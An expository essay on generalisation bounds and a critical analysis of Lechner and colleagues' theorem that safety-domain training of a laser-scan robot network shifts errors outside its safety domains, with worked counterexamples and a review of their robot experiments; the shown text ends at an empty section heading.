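# Training loss as a bound on expected loss: validity for neural networks and use in safety arguments

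## Training loss, expected loss and error outside a domain

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how far a model's average error on its training examples can be from its average error on fresh examples from the same source. Such bounds come from statistical learning theory, which studies when a conclusion from a finite sample holds for the source as a whole. People who argue about the safety of machine-learning systems use them either to show that a system errs rarely enough for its job, or to show that it must still err and then work out where. The first use requires an upper bound on the error on fresh examples and the second requires a lower bound, and a proof of one does not prove the other.

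### A robot that steers by laser scan

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. Its laser rangefinder takes 541 distance readings per scan, and a neural network maps each scan to one of seven motor commands: stay, forward, forward left, forward right, backward, backward left or backward right. The team collected 2,705 scans labelled with the correct commands for training and another 570 for validation.

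Here x is a scan, y is the correct command and f is the network, so f(x) is the command the network gives. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 0 for a perfect command and larger for a worse one. The simplest choice, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain in *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct command and 1 for a wrong one. The average loss is then the fraction of wrong commands. A designer might well prefer a graded loss, since driving forward into someone is worse than veering slightly left. The definitions below work for any loss between 0 and 1.

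The theory models the source of the scans as a data distribution P, which fixes how probable each pair of scan and correct command is. P is unknown, and the theory assumes nothing about its shape, but it does assume that P stays fixed and that each training example is an independent draw from it. Such examples are called "independent and identically distributed", or iid. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard the assumption as safe for a large collection of handwritten digits from many writers, but badly wrong in drug discovery, where chemists pick by hand which compounds to test. The assumption can also fail for a robot's log. If someone records scans during one continuous drive, each scan nearly repeats the one before it, so 2,705 such scans hold much less information than 2,705 independent ones.

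Two averages now follow. The training loss is the average over the n training examples:

R_n(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x_1), y_1) + … + ℓ(f(x_n), y_n)]

The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for a fresh pair (x, y) from P

Anyone with the data can compute R_n, but computing R would require knowing P. The difference R − R_n is the generalisation gap, and it is positive when the network does worse on new scans than on the ones it trained on.

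Terminology varies between authors. R_n is also called "empirical risk" or "training error", and R is also called "risk" or "population loss"; Lechner and colleagues call R "generalized loss". "Generalisation error" is ambiguous. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses it for R, whereas *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) uses it for R − R_n. The gap between R and R_n also has two definitions. *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) takes the absolute value |R − R_n|, while *Rethinking Generalisation* (Guedj, 2026) keeps the sign. The sign matters here because the question is which of the two quantities is larger.

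R_n is an average of n independent draws, so it estimates R well for a network fixed before the scans were collected. In that case R_n scatters around R, and the scatter shrinks as n grows. The estimate is less reliable for a trained network because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a learning algorithm chooses its model after seeing the sample. It usually looks for the empirical risk minimiser, the model with the smallest training loss in some class of candidates, such as all settings of the weights in a given network. This search favours models that happen to suit these particular scans.

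Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, give an extreme case that also applies to the robot. A lookup table could store all 2,705 training scans with their commands and return a wrong command for every other scan. Its training loss would be 0, but its expected loss would be close to 1, because a fresh scan of 541 readings will almost never match a stored one exactly. A trained model's training loss therefore tends to be lower than its expected loss, which makes it plausible that training loss is a floor under expected loss. Training loss is not guaranteed to be lower, however, because an unlucky sample can contain more than its share of awkward scans and leave training loss R_n above expected loss R.

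Held-out loss, the average loss on iid examples not used to train or choose the model, avoids the problem of selection. The model is fixed independently of these examples, so its loss on each one is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss R. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) builds a training method on this fact. With standard training, the network of Lechner and colleagues gave the right command on 98.8% of the training scans and 84.7% of the validation scans. Its 0-1 loss was therefore 0.012 in training and 0.153 in validation, an estimated gap of 0.141.

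Test error minus training error only estimates the gap between expected and training loss. Bandeira and colleagues warn that treating it as the gap itself can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and changes in the distribution. With 570 independent scans, noise in the test set gives a held-out loss of 0.153 a standard error of about 0.015. Reuse is harder for outsiders to detect than noise. If a team compares twenty networks on the same 570 scans and keeps the best, it has used those scans to choose the model, so they no longer count as held-out. If the scans come from a continuous recording, near-copies of the training scans can also end up in the test set and make the network look better than it is.

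### Bounds from above and from below

An upper bound on expected loss has the form

R ≤ R_n + B

where B is a slack that depends on the number of examples and on how rich the class of candidate models is. Bousquet and colleagues call this an error bound. It holds with a stated probability over the draw of the training sample, say 99%, because any sample can turn out to be freakish. A bound of this form supports the claim that a system errs rarely enough, and Guedj describes generalisation bounds as, among other things, a "safety check". The slack has to be small for the check to mean anything. On a loss between 0 and 1, a slack of 1 rules nothing out.

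Pai's work on aircraft uses expected loss to set a safety requirement. His example is a camera system that looks for no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew. He proves that under 0-1 loss, the expected loss R of a binary classifier equals its probability of giving a wrong answer, which lets him translate a safety target for the whole alert into a ceiling on R of 0.124 per image. The ceiling can be this high because the system pools twelve images before it decides, so a few misses do little harm. Since nobody can compute R, Pai instead asks for a miss rate of at most 0.1 on representative test data, which leaves some margin for error in the estimate.

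A lower bound runs the other way:

R ≥ R_n − B′

with a slack B′ that need not equal B. If the robot's training loss is 0.05 and the slack is 0.01, its expected loss is at least 0.04, and some error must remain somewhere among the scans it will meet. Lechner and colleagues rest their argument on a bound of this kind, with no slack at all: they assume that the training loss is a lower bound on the expected loss. From this they infer that a network whose training forces good behaviour in certain dangerous situations carries its remaining error elsewhere.

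Some theorems bound |R − R_n|, which gives both inequalities. Many others bound only how far R can exceed R_n, because researchers mostly worry about a model being worse than it looks. Those theorems don't give a lower bound on R, so the type of theorem cited matters to anyone who needs one.

We can also show that some error must remain without using training loss. If the person labelling the scans sometimes steers left around a box and sometimes right, identical scans have different correct commands, and no network can get all of them right. Bousquet and colleagues use the term "Bayes risk" for the smallest expected loss that any function can reach, so every model's R is at least that large. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people 1.70 metres tall are male, even the best guess at that height is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes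 risk is hard to use as a floor because it depends on the unknown P. Training loss is an appealing substitute because the engineer already has it.

### Splitting the loss between a region and the rest

Neither kind of bound locates the error. For that, choose a region S of the input space, for instance all scans that show an object within 20 centimetres of the robot's front. Let p be the probability that a fresh scan falls in S. Let R_in be the expected loss on scans inside S and R_out the expected loss on all other scans. Then

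R = p · R_in + (1 − p) · R_out

The overall average is the average of the two parts, each weighted by how often it occurs. The identity holds for any model, however anyone trained it, and p only has to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for both parts to have a meaning. Solving for the loss outside the region gives

R_out = (R − p · R_in) / (1 − p)

Suppose a fifth of all scans fall in the region S, so p = 0.2, the overall expected loss is R = 0.05, and the expected loss inside S is R_in = 0.01. The region contributes 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 to the total. The remaining 0.048 must come from the other four fifths of the scans, so the expected loss outside S is R_out = 0.048 / 0.8 = 0.06.

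Loss outside the region is higher than the average of 0.05, as it has to be whenever loss inside is lower. How much higher depends on p. A rearrangement of the identity makes this plain:

R_out − R = [p / (1 − p)] · (R − R_in)

With p = 0.2, the factor in front is 0.25, so if the error inside S is 0.04 below the average, the error outside is 0.01 above it. If only one scan in a thousand fell in S, the same error inside S would put R_out at about 0.05004, which no experiment with a few hundred scans could distinguish from the average.

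The identity allows the loss inside S to fall without the loss outside it rising. If a network has a loss of 0.05 both inside and outside S, and retraining lowers R_in to 0.01 while leaving R_out unchanged, the overall loss falls to 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.042. The identity forces error to appear outside S only when it is combined with a lower bound on R. Given R ≥ 0.04 and R_in = 0.01, for example, the loss outside is at least (0.04 − 0.002) / 0.8 = 0.0475, well above the loss inside.

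### Two meanings of "out-of-domain"

In the identity, "outside" means outside S. The scans there are ordinary ones that the robot encounters every day, and they appear in the training data in proportion to how often they occur. For example, an open corridor with a person two metres ahead is outside the region of close obstacles, and the training data include many corridors.

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "out-of-domain", and the similar term "out-of-distribution", in a different sense, to describe inputs from a source other than the one that produced the training data. For the robot, this might be a building with glass walls, which reflect a laser beam differently from plaster, or a scanner remounted at knee height. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) defines this as a difference between the training and test distributions, usually called distribution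 shift. The survey adds that no model can generalise to a test distribution that bears no resemblance to the training distribution. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the label does not specify what has changed, which might be the robot's starting positions, its sensors or the way its surroundings respond.

Writers use the two terms loosely enough to cause confusion. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) found that earlier papers on language models had defined them in different ways or treated them as interchangeable. Writers on runtime monitoring, where a second program watches a network for inputs it may mishandle, sometimes treat the distribution itself as a region. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a common practice in which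 the "in-distribution domain" contains everything drawn from the same distribution as the training set, and the monitor should flag everything else. That definition does not depend on whether the network would err on a given input.

A bound on R obtained from the training data also constrains loss outside a region, because the identity makes that loss one of the two parts of R. Loss outside the distribution is not part of R, so the bound does not constrain it. The robot's expected loss in the glass building is an average over a different distribution, so it could be 0.01 or 0.9 without any change to R, R_in or R_out.

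The 2021 argument by Lechner and colleagues compares expected loss inside and outside their safety domains, the sets of scans on which they require a stated output. Both losses are for samples from the data distribution, and the loss outside is R_out, so the theorem does not apply to unfamiliar buildings. The safety domains, however, can include scans from outside the distribution. In one version, a domain contains every scan in which three neighbouring readings are at most 20 centimetres and all the others are between 0 and 3 metres. Many of these scans are jagged patterns that no real room would produce, so they add nothing to p, and the network's loss on them does not affect R.

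## The argument that safety training leaves errors elsewhere

Lechner and colleagues state their claim about the remaining error as a theorem. Under some assumptions, a safety-trained network has at least as much expected loss outside its safety domains as inside them. The proof uses the lower bound on expected loss halfway through.

### Training on worst cases

Ordinary training minimises the training loss R_n but doesn't limit what the network does between the training examples, where a tiny change to an input can flip the output. The robot's second network uses a camera to detect hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Lechner and colleagues changed one of this network's outputs from stop to go by changing each pixel by at most two steps on a 256-step brightness scale.

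Adversarial training is the usual remedy. For each training input, it finds the input within a small distance ε with the largest loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. The label stays the same because changing the brightness by two steps doesn't turn one gesture into another.

Lechner and colleagues generalise this to "safety-domain training", in which the designer chooses the regions. Each safety domain D_i comes with its required output z_i. The laser network has 240 domains, one for each position that a close obstacle can take across the robot's front, and the requirement in each is that the network give none of the three forward commands. Training then minimises

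R_n(f) + λ · W(f), where W(f) = (1/k) · [M_1(f) + … + M_k(f)]

Here k is the number of domains and M_i(f) is the worst-case loss in domain D_i, the largest value of ℓ(f(x), z_i) over all x in D_i. The weight λ sets how much the worst cases count relative to the training data. With R_n = 0.03, λ = 0.5 and two domains whose worst-case losses of 0.2 and 0.4 average 0.3, the total is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18.

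M_i is hard to compute because a domain contains too many inputs to try one by one. Searching along the gradient of the loss is fast but can miss the worst input and so give too small a value. The alternative is to compute an upper bound on the loss. Interval bound propagation, which Lechner and colleagues used for the laser network, starts from the range of each reading (for example, 0 to 20 centimetres for the close ones) and bounds the values each unit can take, layer by layer. The resulting bound on the loss may be well above the true maximum but cannot be below it.

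Their Algorithm 1 repeatedly draws a batch of training examples and a batch of domains, computes the gradient of the combined loss, changes the weights, and recomputes the largest worst-case loss over all the domains. It is meant to stop when that largest loss is no higher than a safety threshold δ. As printed, though, the loop continues while the number of passes is below a minimum *and* the largest loss is above δ, so it ends as soon as either condition fails. A run could reach the minimum number of passes and stop with a worst-case loss of 0.5 when δ is 0.1. Replacing "and" with "or" would keep the loop running until it had made the minimum number of passes and the largest loss was no higher than δ. The same "and" appears in Mathias Lechner's doctoral thesis, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022), but the thesis also describes the procedure in words as training until the upper bound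 on the loss is below the threshold, which is the only version for which the theorem makes sense.

### Three kinds of error

Lechner and colleagues sort errors by where they fall. All three of their definitions use a threshold η on the loss.

A transient error is a single input with loss above η, where all other inputs within some distance of it have loss below η. For example, a robot might misread one camera frame and read the next one correctly. A systematic error is a loss above η on every input, as with a robot that always steers a little to the left. A conditional error is a set of inputs on which the average loss is above η, while the average over all other inputs is below η. A robot that drives well except in narrow corridors has a conditional error.

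The harm an error causes depends on the machine. Lechner points out that a car that misses another vehicle in one frame out of thirty can average out the mistake across frames, whereas a robot arm that misjudges one frame may drop a heavy object.

Even a tiny difference in loss can meet the definition of a conditional error. If the average loss is 0.0101 on one set and 0.0100 on the rest, a threshold between the two makes the first set a conditional error. Almost any division of the inputs will produce one, so the existence of a conditional error matters less than its size.

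Lechner and colleagues also prove that transient and systematic errors are special cases of conditional errors. They conclude that adversarial training can lead to them, but this doesn't follow, because training that causes conditional errors need not cause any particular special case. A systematic error also doesn't quite fit the definition of a conditional error, since it covers every input and leaves no others to average over. In his thesis, Lechner redefines systematic error as the ratio of the average loss to the worst loss, which is close to 1 when error is spread evenly and close to 0 when it is concentrated at one point.

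### The theorem and its proof

Let the region S be all the safety domains taken together. Theorem 1 states that

R_in ≤ R_out

for a network that Algorithm 1 has trained on iid data. Lechner and colleagues make three general assumptions. Training loss is a lower bound on expected loss. The safety domains are bounded sets. And the data do not conflict with the domains, so that a sample x_i lying in D_j has the label y_i = z_j. The theorem adds a condition on the threshold: δ must be no larger than the total R_n + λW that training minimises. They include it to exclude cases where fitting the data is trivial, since a network with no error anywhere would have none to leave outside.

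The proof has two halves. For a scan x in domain D_i with correct command y,

ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ M_i ≤ max(M_1, …, M_k) ≤ δ

If y is the required output z_i, the loss at x is at most the worst loss in its domain, which is at most the worst loss over all domains. Algorithm 1 has reduced the worst loss over all domains to δ or less. (The printed proof has "= δ" here, but the algorithm gives "≤ δ", which is all the argument needs.) Averaging over the scans in S gives R_in ≤ δ.

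For scans outside the domains, the proof has

R_out ≥ R_n ≥ δ

and gives the generalisation bound as the reason for R_out ≥ R_n. Putting the halves together yields R_in ≤ δ ≤ R_out.

Several of these steps do not follow from the stated assumptions alone. The repair and counterexamples below are not in the paper, but they use only its definitions and the splitting identity, R = p · R_in + (1 − p) · R_out.

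### From the overall average to the outside region

The assumed lower bound, R ≥ R_n, applies to the average over all scans. The proof uses it for only the scans outside the domains, where it can fail. Suppose R_n = 0.04 and a fifth of scans fall in the domains, with R_in = 0.17 inside them and R_out = 0.02 outside. Then R = 0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.05, which is above R_n as assumed, but R_out is only half of R_n.

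In this example the loss inside the domains is high, which the first half of the proof is supposed to rule out. The identity can therefore repair the step, because it makes R_out − R a positive multiple of R − R_in. If R_in ≤ δ ≤ R_n ≤ R, then R − R_in is at least zero, and so is R_out − R. Hence R_out ≥ R ≥ R_in, which is the theorem. The disputed inequality R_out ≥ R_n also follows, so the proof does not need to assume it.

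The repaired proof uses the training loss only to show that R ≥ δ, and its conclusion follows however that inequality is established. Held-out data could show it without a theorem about training loss. For example, if 570 independent held-out scans gave an average 0-1 loss of 0.10, the standard error would be about 0.013, and a δ of 0.05 would lie about four standard errors below the estimate. The held-out loss and the threshold must use the same loss function.

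### The threshold and the training loss

The repaired proof still assumes δ ≤ R_n, but the theorem only requires δ ≤ R_n + λW. This weaker condition is not sufficient, so the theorem is false as stated.

Suppose that λ = 1 and δ = 0.10, and that training ends with R_n = 0.02 and a worst-case loss of 0.10 in every domain. The total is 0.12, which is above δ as required. Let a tenth of all scans fall in the domains, with R_in = 0.08 and R_out = 0.03. Then R = 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.035, so the training loss R_n is a lower bound on the expected loss R. Every stated premise holds, but the network's expected loss is more than twice as high inside its safety domains as outside.

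The worst-case loss inside the domains counts towards the total, so poor behaviour there helps to satisfy a condition that was meant to guarantee hard data elsewhere. If λ is 1 or more and every domain ends up exactly at the threshold, the condition holds for any training loss, including zero.

A small λ limits the damage. Since W is at most δ, the stated condition implies R_n ≥ (1 − λ)δ. With R ≥ R_n and R_in ≤ δ, the identity then gives

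R_in − R_out ≤ λδ / (1 − p)

For λ = 0.1, δ = 0.10 and p = 0.1, the loss inside could exceed the loss outside by at most about 0.011, so the theorem would be nearly true.

Replacing the condition with δ ≤ R_n removes the counterexample, but the new condition is strong. Each training example inside a domain has a loss of at most δ, so the average over all examples can reach δ only if the examples outside the domains average at least δ. The pattern that the theorem predicts must therefore already hold in the training sample, and the lower bound only extends it to fresh data. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has R_n near zero, so only a tiny δ would satisfy the condition.

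The argument is weaker for adversarial training, which gives the paper its title. Lechner and colleagues treat it as the special case in which each training input has its own domain, the ε-neighbourhood around it, and the separate list of training samples is empty. R_n is then undefined, because an empty list has no average loss. If R_n instead means the average over the original training inputs, each input is at the centre of its own domain, so its loss is at most δ. This gives R_n ≤ δ, but the proof needs R_n ≥ δ. Both can hold only if every training loss equals δ, which would almost never happen in real training.

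The version with R ≥ δ can still apply to adversarial training, because expected loss may exceed training loss, but it then has little content. A new photograph will almost never match a stored one to within two brightness steps at every pixel, so p is practically zero and nearly all new images lie outside the domains. The claim that the errors fall outside the domains then means only that the network makes errors on new images.

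### Labels inside the domains

The first half of the proof relies on the correct command for a fresh scan from the data distribution being the one its domain requires, but the paper assumes this only for the samples. The proof needs the assumption to hold for all the data that can fall in a domain. Suppose 1% of the scans that fall in a domain call for a different command, and 100 training scans fall there. The chance that none of the 100 reveals the conflict is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. A network that always gives the required command would then have R_in = 0.01 under 0-1 loss, although its worst-case loss against the required output is 0.

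In his thesis, Lechner assumes that the correct output is a fixed function of the input. This assumption rules out two correct commands for the same scan, but the correct command could still conflict with the designer's requirement.

The laser robot has a more basic version of this problem. Its domains allow any of four commands: stay and the three backward ones. If someone stands 15 centimetres in front of the robot and the correct command is backward, a network that outputs "stay" meets the safety requirement but is still wrong. It could make this error on every scan in the domains, with a worst-case loss of zero against the requirement and an R_in of 1 against the correct commands. The proof's inequality ℓ(f(x), y) ≤ M_i then fails, so certified safety does not bound R_in. The theorem could still apply with a coarser loss, such as one that counts only going forward when the robot shouldn't,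 but R_out and R_n would then have to use that loss too.

### One network and two regions

Lechner and colleagues head the theorem with the claim that safety-domain training "tend[s] to cause conditional errors". The inequality R_in ≤ R_out compares one network's loss in two regions, so it doesn't establish this causal claim, which requires comparing a network trained with safety domains to one trained without them. Suppose standard training gives a loss of 0.05 everywhere, and safety-domain training gives 0.01 inside the domains and 0.03 outside. The safety-trained network satisfies the inequality even though its loss is lower than the standard network's in both regions.

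A network can be made to meet a requirement in one region of its input space without changing its outputs elsewhere. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu, 2021) shows how to do this for ReLU networks, which compute a different linear function in each of many small regions of the input space. The method adds a small patch network that corrects the output in the region around a faulty input, and it guarantees that outputs away from that region don't change. Repairing a network this way need not move any error into ordinary driving.

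But training on extra requirements can also do harm elsewhere, even when the requirements are correct and the model is flexible enough to meet them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model of three features. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 1, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. A single training example with features (0, 0, 1) fixes the third weight at 1 and leaves the other two at 0, so only the first weight is wrong, by 1.

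Adding the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, requires the first two weights to sum to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. This improves the first weight but makes the second wrong by 0.5. If the two features are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 1 and 10, the expected squared error on ordinary data rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, even though the added label is correct.

The harm comes from the rule that chooses among models that fit the training data. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the harm cannot occur in their linear setting when the features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or when the examples determine every weight. They also prove that robust self-training avoids the harm there by using unlabelled inputs to keep the new model's predictions close to those of the standard model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, neural networks trained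 this way did better on both ordinary and perturbed images than those given plain adversarial training. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy less as the labelled training set grew. Whether safety training pushes error elsewhere therefore depends on the method and the amount of data, neither of which appears in Theorem 1.

Lechner's thesis gives another reason to expect such harm, based on a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke under which a model needs at least nd parameters to fit n examples of dimension d smoothly. Lechner infers that adversarial training of a smaller model must introduce errors somewhere. For the laser network, nd is 2,705 × 541, or about 1.46 million, and the network has only 361,127 parameters. His argument is a better candidate for a causal explanation than Theorem 1, but the theorem he cites concerns smoothness around the data, which is a different requirement from good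 behaviour in a few large domains. Size alone also did not solve the problem, since *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) widened the network to 5.7 million parameters and the safety-trained versions were still less accurate than the standard ones.

### Errors near the boundaries

Lechner and colleagues also conclude (their Implication 1) that the errors that safety-domain training introduces tend to lie near the boundaries of the domains. Here they do compare two networks, one safety-trained and one with standard training, and ask where a sample can lie if the safety-trained network has the higher expected loss on it.

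The argument also relies on two assumptions. "Locality" means that there is a distance K beyond which the network's loss on one sample gives no information about its loss on another. "Training stability" means that retraining a network does not change its expected loss on a sample.

The intended argument is by contradiction. Suppose the sample, on which the two networks differ, lies farther than K from every domain. By locality, what happens in the domains doesn't affect it. Removing the domains turns safety-domain training into standard training, and by stability the loss on the sample stays the same. This contradicts the assumption that the networks differ on the sample, so it must lie within K of some domain.

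The paper's formal statement reverses the distance inequality. It puts the sample at a distance of K *or more* from every point of every domain, which is the opposite of the heading's claim. The proof makes a corresponding error by applying locality to points closer than K, which the assumption does not cover. Both errors are easy to correct by requiring the sample to lie within K of at least one point in at least one domain.

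Even with the inequality corrected, Lechner and colleagues' conclusion that the sample is outside the domains does not follow from Theorem 1, because the theorem compares averages over regions, not losses on individual samples. A scan inside a domain could have a loss of 0.001 after standard training and 0.005 after safety-domain training, both below a δ of 0.01.

Another problem is that the locality assumption describes whether losses at two points vary together, whereas the proof depends on what happens to the loss when the designer removes the domains from training. Suppose every run of safety-domain training ends with exactly zero loss throughout the domains. Learning that the loss there is zero then gives no new information about the loss at a distant scan, so locality holds. Training on the domains may still have changed the network's behaviour at that scan in every run. The proof would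 work if locality meant that adding or removing a domain leaves the loss unchanged beyond distance K, but that assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion.

Some evidence supports a weaker kind of locality. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier "locally elastic" if a training step on one example changes its predictions much more for similar inputs than for dissimilar ones. For example, a step on a picture of an Egyptian cat should change predictions for a Persian cat more than for a trailer truck. In the paper's illustration, the nonlinear classifier has this property and the linear one does not, which fits the three-feature example, where one extra data point changes predictions at any distance. Experiments in *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that the preference for related inputs appears early, well before accuracy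 levels off. However, these results concern relative effects, and a small effect on distant inputs can build up over many training steps. Lechner trained the safety-trained laser networks for 2,000 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the standard one.

The stability assumption is hard to interpret as written. Nothing random remains to average over once the network and sample are fixed, so the expectation is presumably over repeated training runs. Any one training procedure then satisfies the assumption automatically, because all its runs share the same average. Individual runs can still differ a good deal. In the 2022 follow-up, the accuracy of standard networks with the original settings had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points over five random starts, depending on width, and for the two milder safety levels it was mostly between 2 and 5 points. Differences between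 one safety-trained network and one standard network could therefore be unrelated to the domains.

"Near" also needs a scale, because input readings are bounded and a large enough K makes every sample near every domain. Suppose every one of the 541 readings in a laser scan is one metre. Lowering three neighbouring readings in front to 20 centimetres moves the scan into one of the mildest domains, a Euclidean distance of √3 × 0.8, or about 1.4 metres. Lengthening all 541 readings by ten centimetres moves it √541 × 0.1, or about 2.3 metres. By this measure the scan is closer to a collision than to a slightly larger version of the same room. If distance means the largest change in any one reading, the two distances are 0.8 and 0.1 metres, and the order reverses. Lechner and colleagues don't specify which distance they mean.

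A simpler argument gives Implication 1 some support. A neural network's scores vary continuously with its input, so if training changes them at the edge of a domain, it must also change them just outside, where a different command may be correct. Even Fu's patches need some margin over which to fade out. Side effects are therefore likely near a boundary, though they may also occur farther away. Lechner's thesis rightly says only that the robot's failures suggest where the errors are.

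### The argument that survives

A version of the theorem holds for any network, whatever the training method. Suppose that the expected loss inside the domains is at most δ, measured against correct labels, and that the overall expected loss is at least some number r. Then

R_out − R_in ≥ (r − δ) / (1 − p)

If r = 0.15, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the expected loss outside the domains exceeds the loss inside by at least 0.125. We can get r from held-out data, from unavoidable label noise, or from the training loss minus a slack. Only the last requires the lower bound that Lechner and colleagues assume, and whether trained networks satisfy that bound is a separate question.

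The argument is even simpler under 0-1 loss because it doesn't need a lower bound. The worst-case loss is then either 0 or 1, so any threshold below 1 requires it to be 0. If the labels agree with the requirement throughout the domains, R_in = 0 and all the error is outside the domains, so R_out = R / (1 − p).

To blame safety training for the outside error, one has to apply the identity to two networks. Write R′ for the losses of the safety-trained network and R for those of the standard one. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

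(1 − p) · (R′_out − R_out) = (R′ − R) − p · (R′_in − R_in)

If safety training raises the overall loss without raising the loss inside the domains, it must have raised the loss outside. Suppose the overall loss rises from 0.15 to 0.22 while the loss inside falls from 0.05 to 0.01, again with p = 0.2. The loss outside then rises by (0.07 + 0.008) / 0.8, or about 0.098. This argument needs no assumption about training loss, but it requires measuring both networks inside the domains as well as overall, because the increase could be there. For example, a robot that has learned to stay put when it should back away gets worse inside its safety domains. With p = 0.2, a rise of 0.35 there would account for the whole overall increase of 0.07.

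## What the robot experiments measured

In 2021, Lechner and colleagues compared standard and safety-trained networks by their overall accuracy and by how well a real robot performed with each. They did not report accuracy separately inside and outside the safety domains.

### Two networks and seven scenarios

The gesture network, which switches the robot on and off, is a ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned its last few layers on 1,825 images of three classes: enable, disable and idle. They used an attack radius ε of 0, 1 or 2 levels on the 256-level brightness scale, where 0 means ordinary training. They found the attacks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that, according to the gradient, should raise the loss. This takes only one step,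 so it needs little computation, but it can miss the worst image within the radius.

The scan network is a nine-layer convolutional network that drives the robot from its laser readings. It is trained on 2,705 scans at one of four safety levels. Level 0 is standard training. At level 1, the domains contain scans with three neighbouring readings of at most 20 centimetres and all others at most 3 metres. Level 2 requires only one close reading, and level 3 also allows the other readings to reach 4 metres, so each level's domains include those of the level below. For levels 1 to 3, interval bound propagation certifies the network's behaviour throughout each domain.

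The team then tested each network in seven scenarios. The scan network passed a scenario only if the robot manoeuvred correctly throughout. For the gesture network, the team counted only misread gestures that changed the robot's mode, so a false "enable" did not count if the robot was already active.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
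| Scan | Level 0 (standard) | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 passed |
| Scan | Level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 passed |
| Scan | Level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 passed |
| Scan | Level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 passed |
| Gesture | ε = 0 (standard) | 99.7% | 98.4% | 2 errors |
| Gesture | ε = 1 | 52.0% (under attack) | 92.8% | 2 errors |
| Gesture | ε = 2 | 32.5% (under attack) | 71.9% | 18 errors |

The level 1 scan network failed to steer around boxes and to get through a narrow hallway. The level 2 network also failed to drive through a gate, and the level 3 network failed even the plain scenario. The standard network passed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues constructed an attack against it, a scan with a large object 10 centimetres in front of the robot for which the network's output was to drive forward. The seven scenarios included no such attack, so they tested only ordinary driving.

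Seven scenarios are too few to distinguish networks that perform similarly. If the level 1 network were as reliable as the standard one, and their results differed in exactly two scenarios, the level 1 network would be the one that failed in both a quarter of the time. The evidence of a difference is much stronger for the strictest settings. The level 3 network did worse than the standard one in all seven scenarios, as did the gesture network with ε = 2. For each of these networks, the chance of that result would be 1 in 128 if it were as good as the standard one.

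### Training accuracy and the lower bound

The theorem assumes that training loss is a lower bound on expected loss, and the scan network's error rates are consistent with this. Its training error was lower than its validation error at every level: 1.2% and 15.3% at level 0, 0.3% and 23.2% at level 1, 2.9% and 26.6% at level 2, and 42.7% and 46.8% at level 3. The smallest difference, 4.1 percentage points at level 3, is about two standard errors.

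However, accuracy is only a stand-in for loss. Gradient training needs a loss that changes gradually with the network's confidence, so two networks with equal accuracy can have very different losses if one is much more confident in its errors. The repaired proof requires the threshold δ to be below the training loss, but we can't check this from the tables because Lechner and colleagues report neither δ nor the final training losses.

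The gesture network appears to violate the assumption. With ε = 1 its training error was 48.0% but its validation error only 7.2%. The explanation is that the training figure is for attacked images and the validation figure is for clean ones. The worst loss within distance ε of a training image is at least as large as the loss on the image itself, so

(1/n) · [A_1(f) + … + A_n(f)] ≥ R_n(f)

where A_i(f) is the largest loss within distance ε of training image i. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, which can be far above the clean expected loss and is therefore not a lower bound on it. The assumption may still hold when both losses are clean or both are under attack, but the table has neither pair for ε = 1 or 2.

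The 32.5% training accuracy at ε = 2 is also very low. In the 2022 follow-up, 905 of the 2,029 gesture images are idle, so a network that always output "idle" would score about 45%, and no attack could change its output. The ε = 2 network evidently failed at its training task, perhaps because adjusting only the last few layers was too restrictive.

Validation data can provide a lower bound on expected loss without any assumption about training loss. The level 2 scan network was wrong on 26.6% of 570 validation scans. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to fall from its expectation, gives

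R ≥ 0.266 − √(ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 570)) ≈ 0.266 − 0.051 = 0.215

with 95% confidence. The network's expected error is therefore at least about 21.5%, provided that the scans are iid and nobody used them to select the model. The assumed lower bound would give only 2.9%, the training error.

Even without the theorem, the validation results and the robot runs support the conclusion that, on this robot, the networks trained for stricter safety levels made more errors overall and the strictest one could not do the job. The overall increase alone does not show where the additional errors fell.

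### Where the scan network's errors fell

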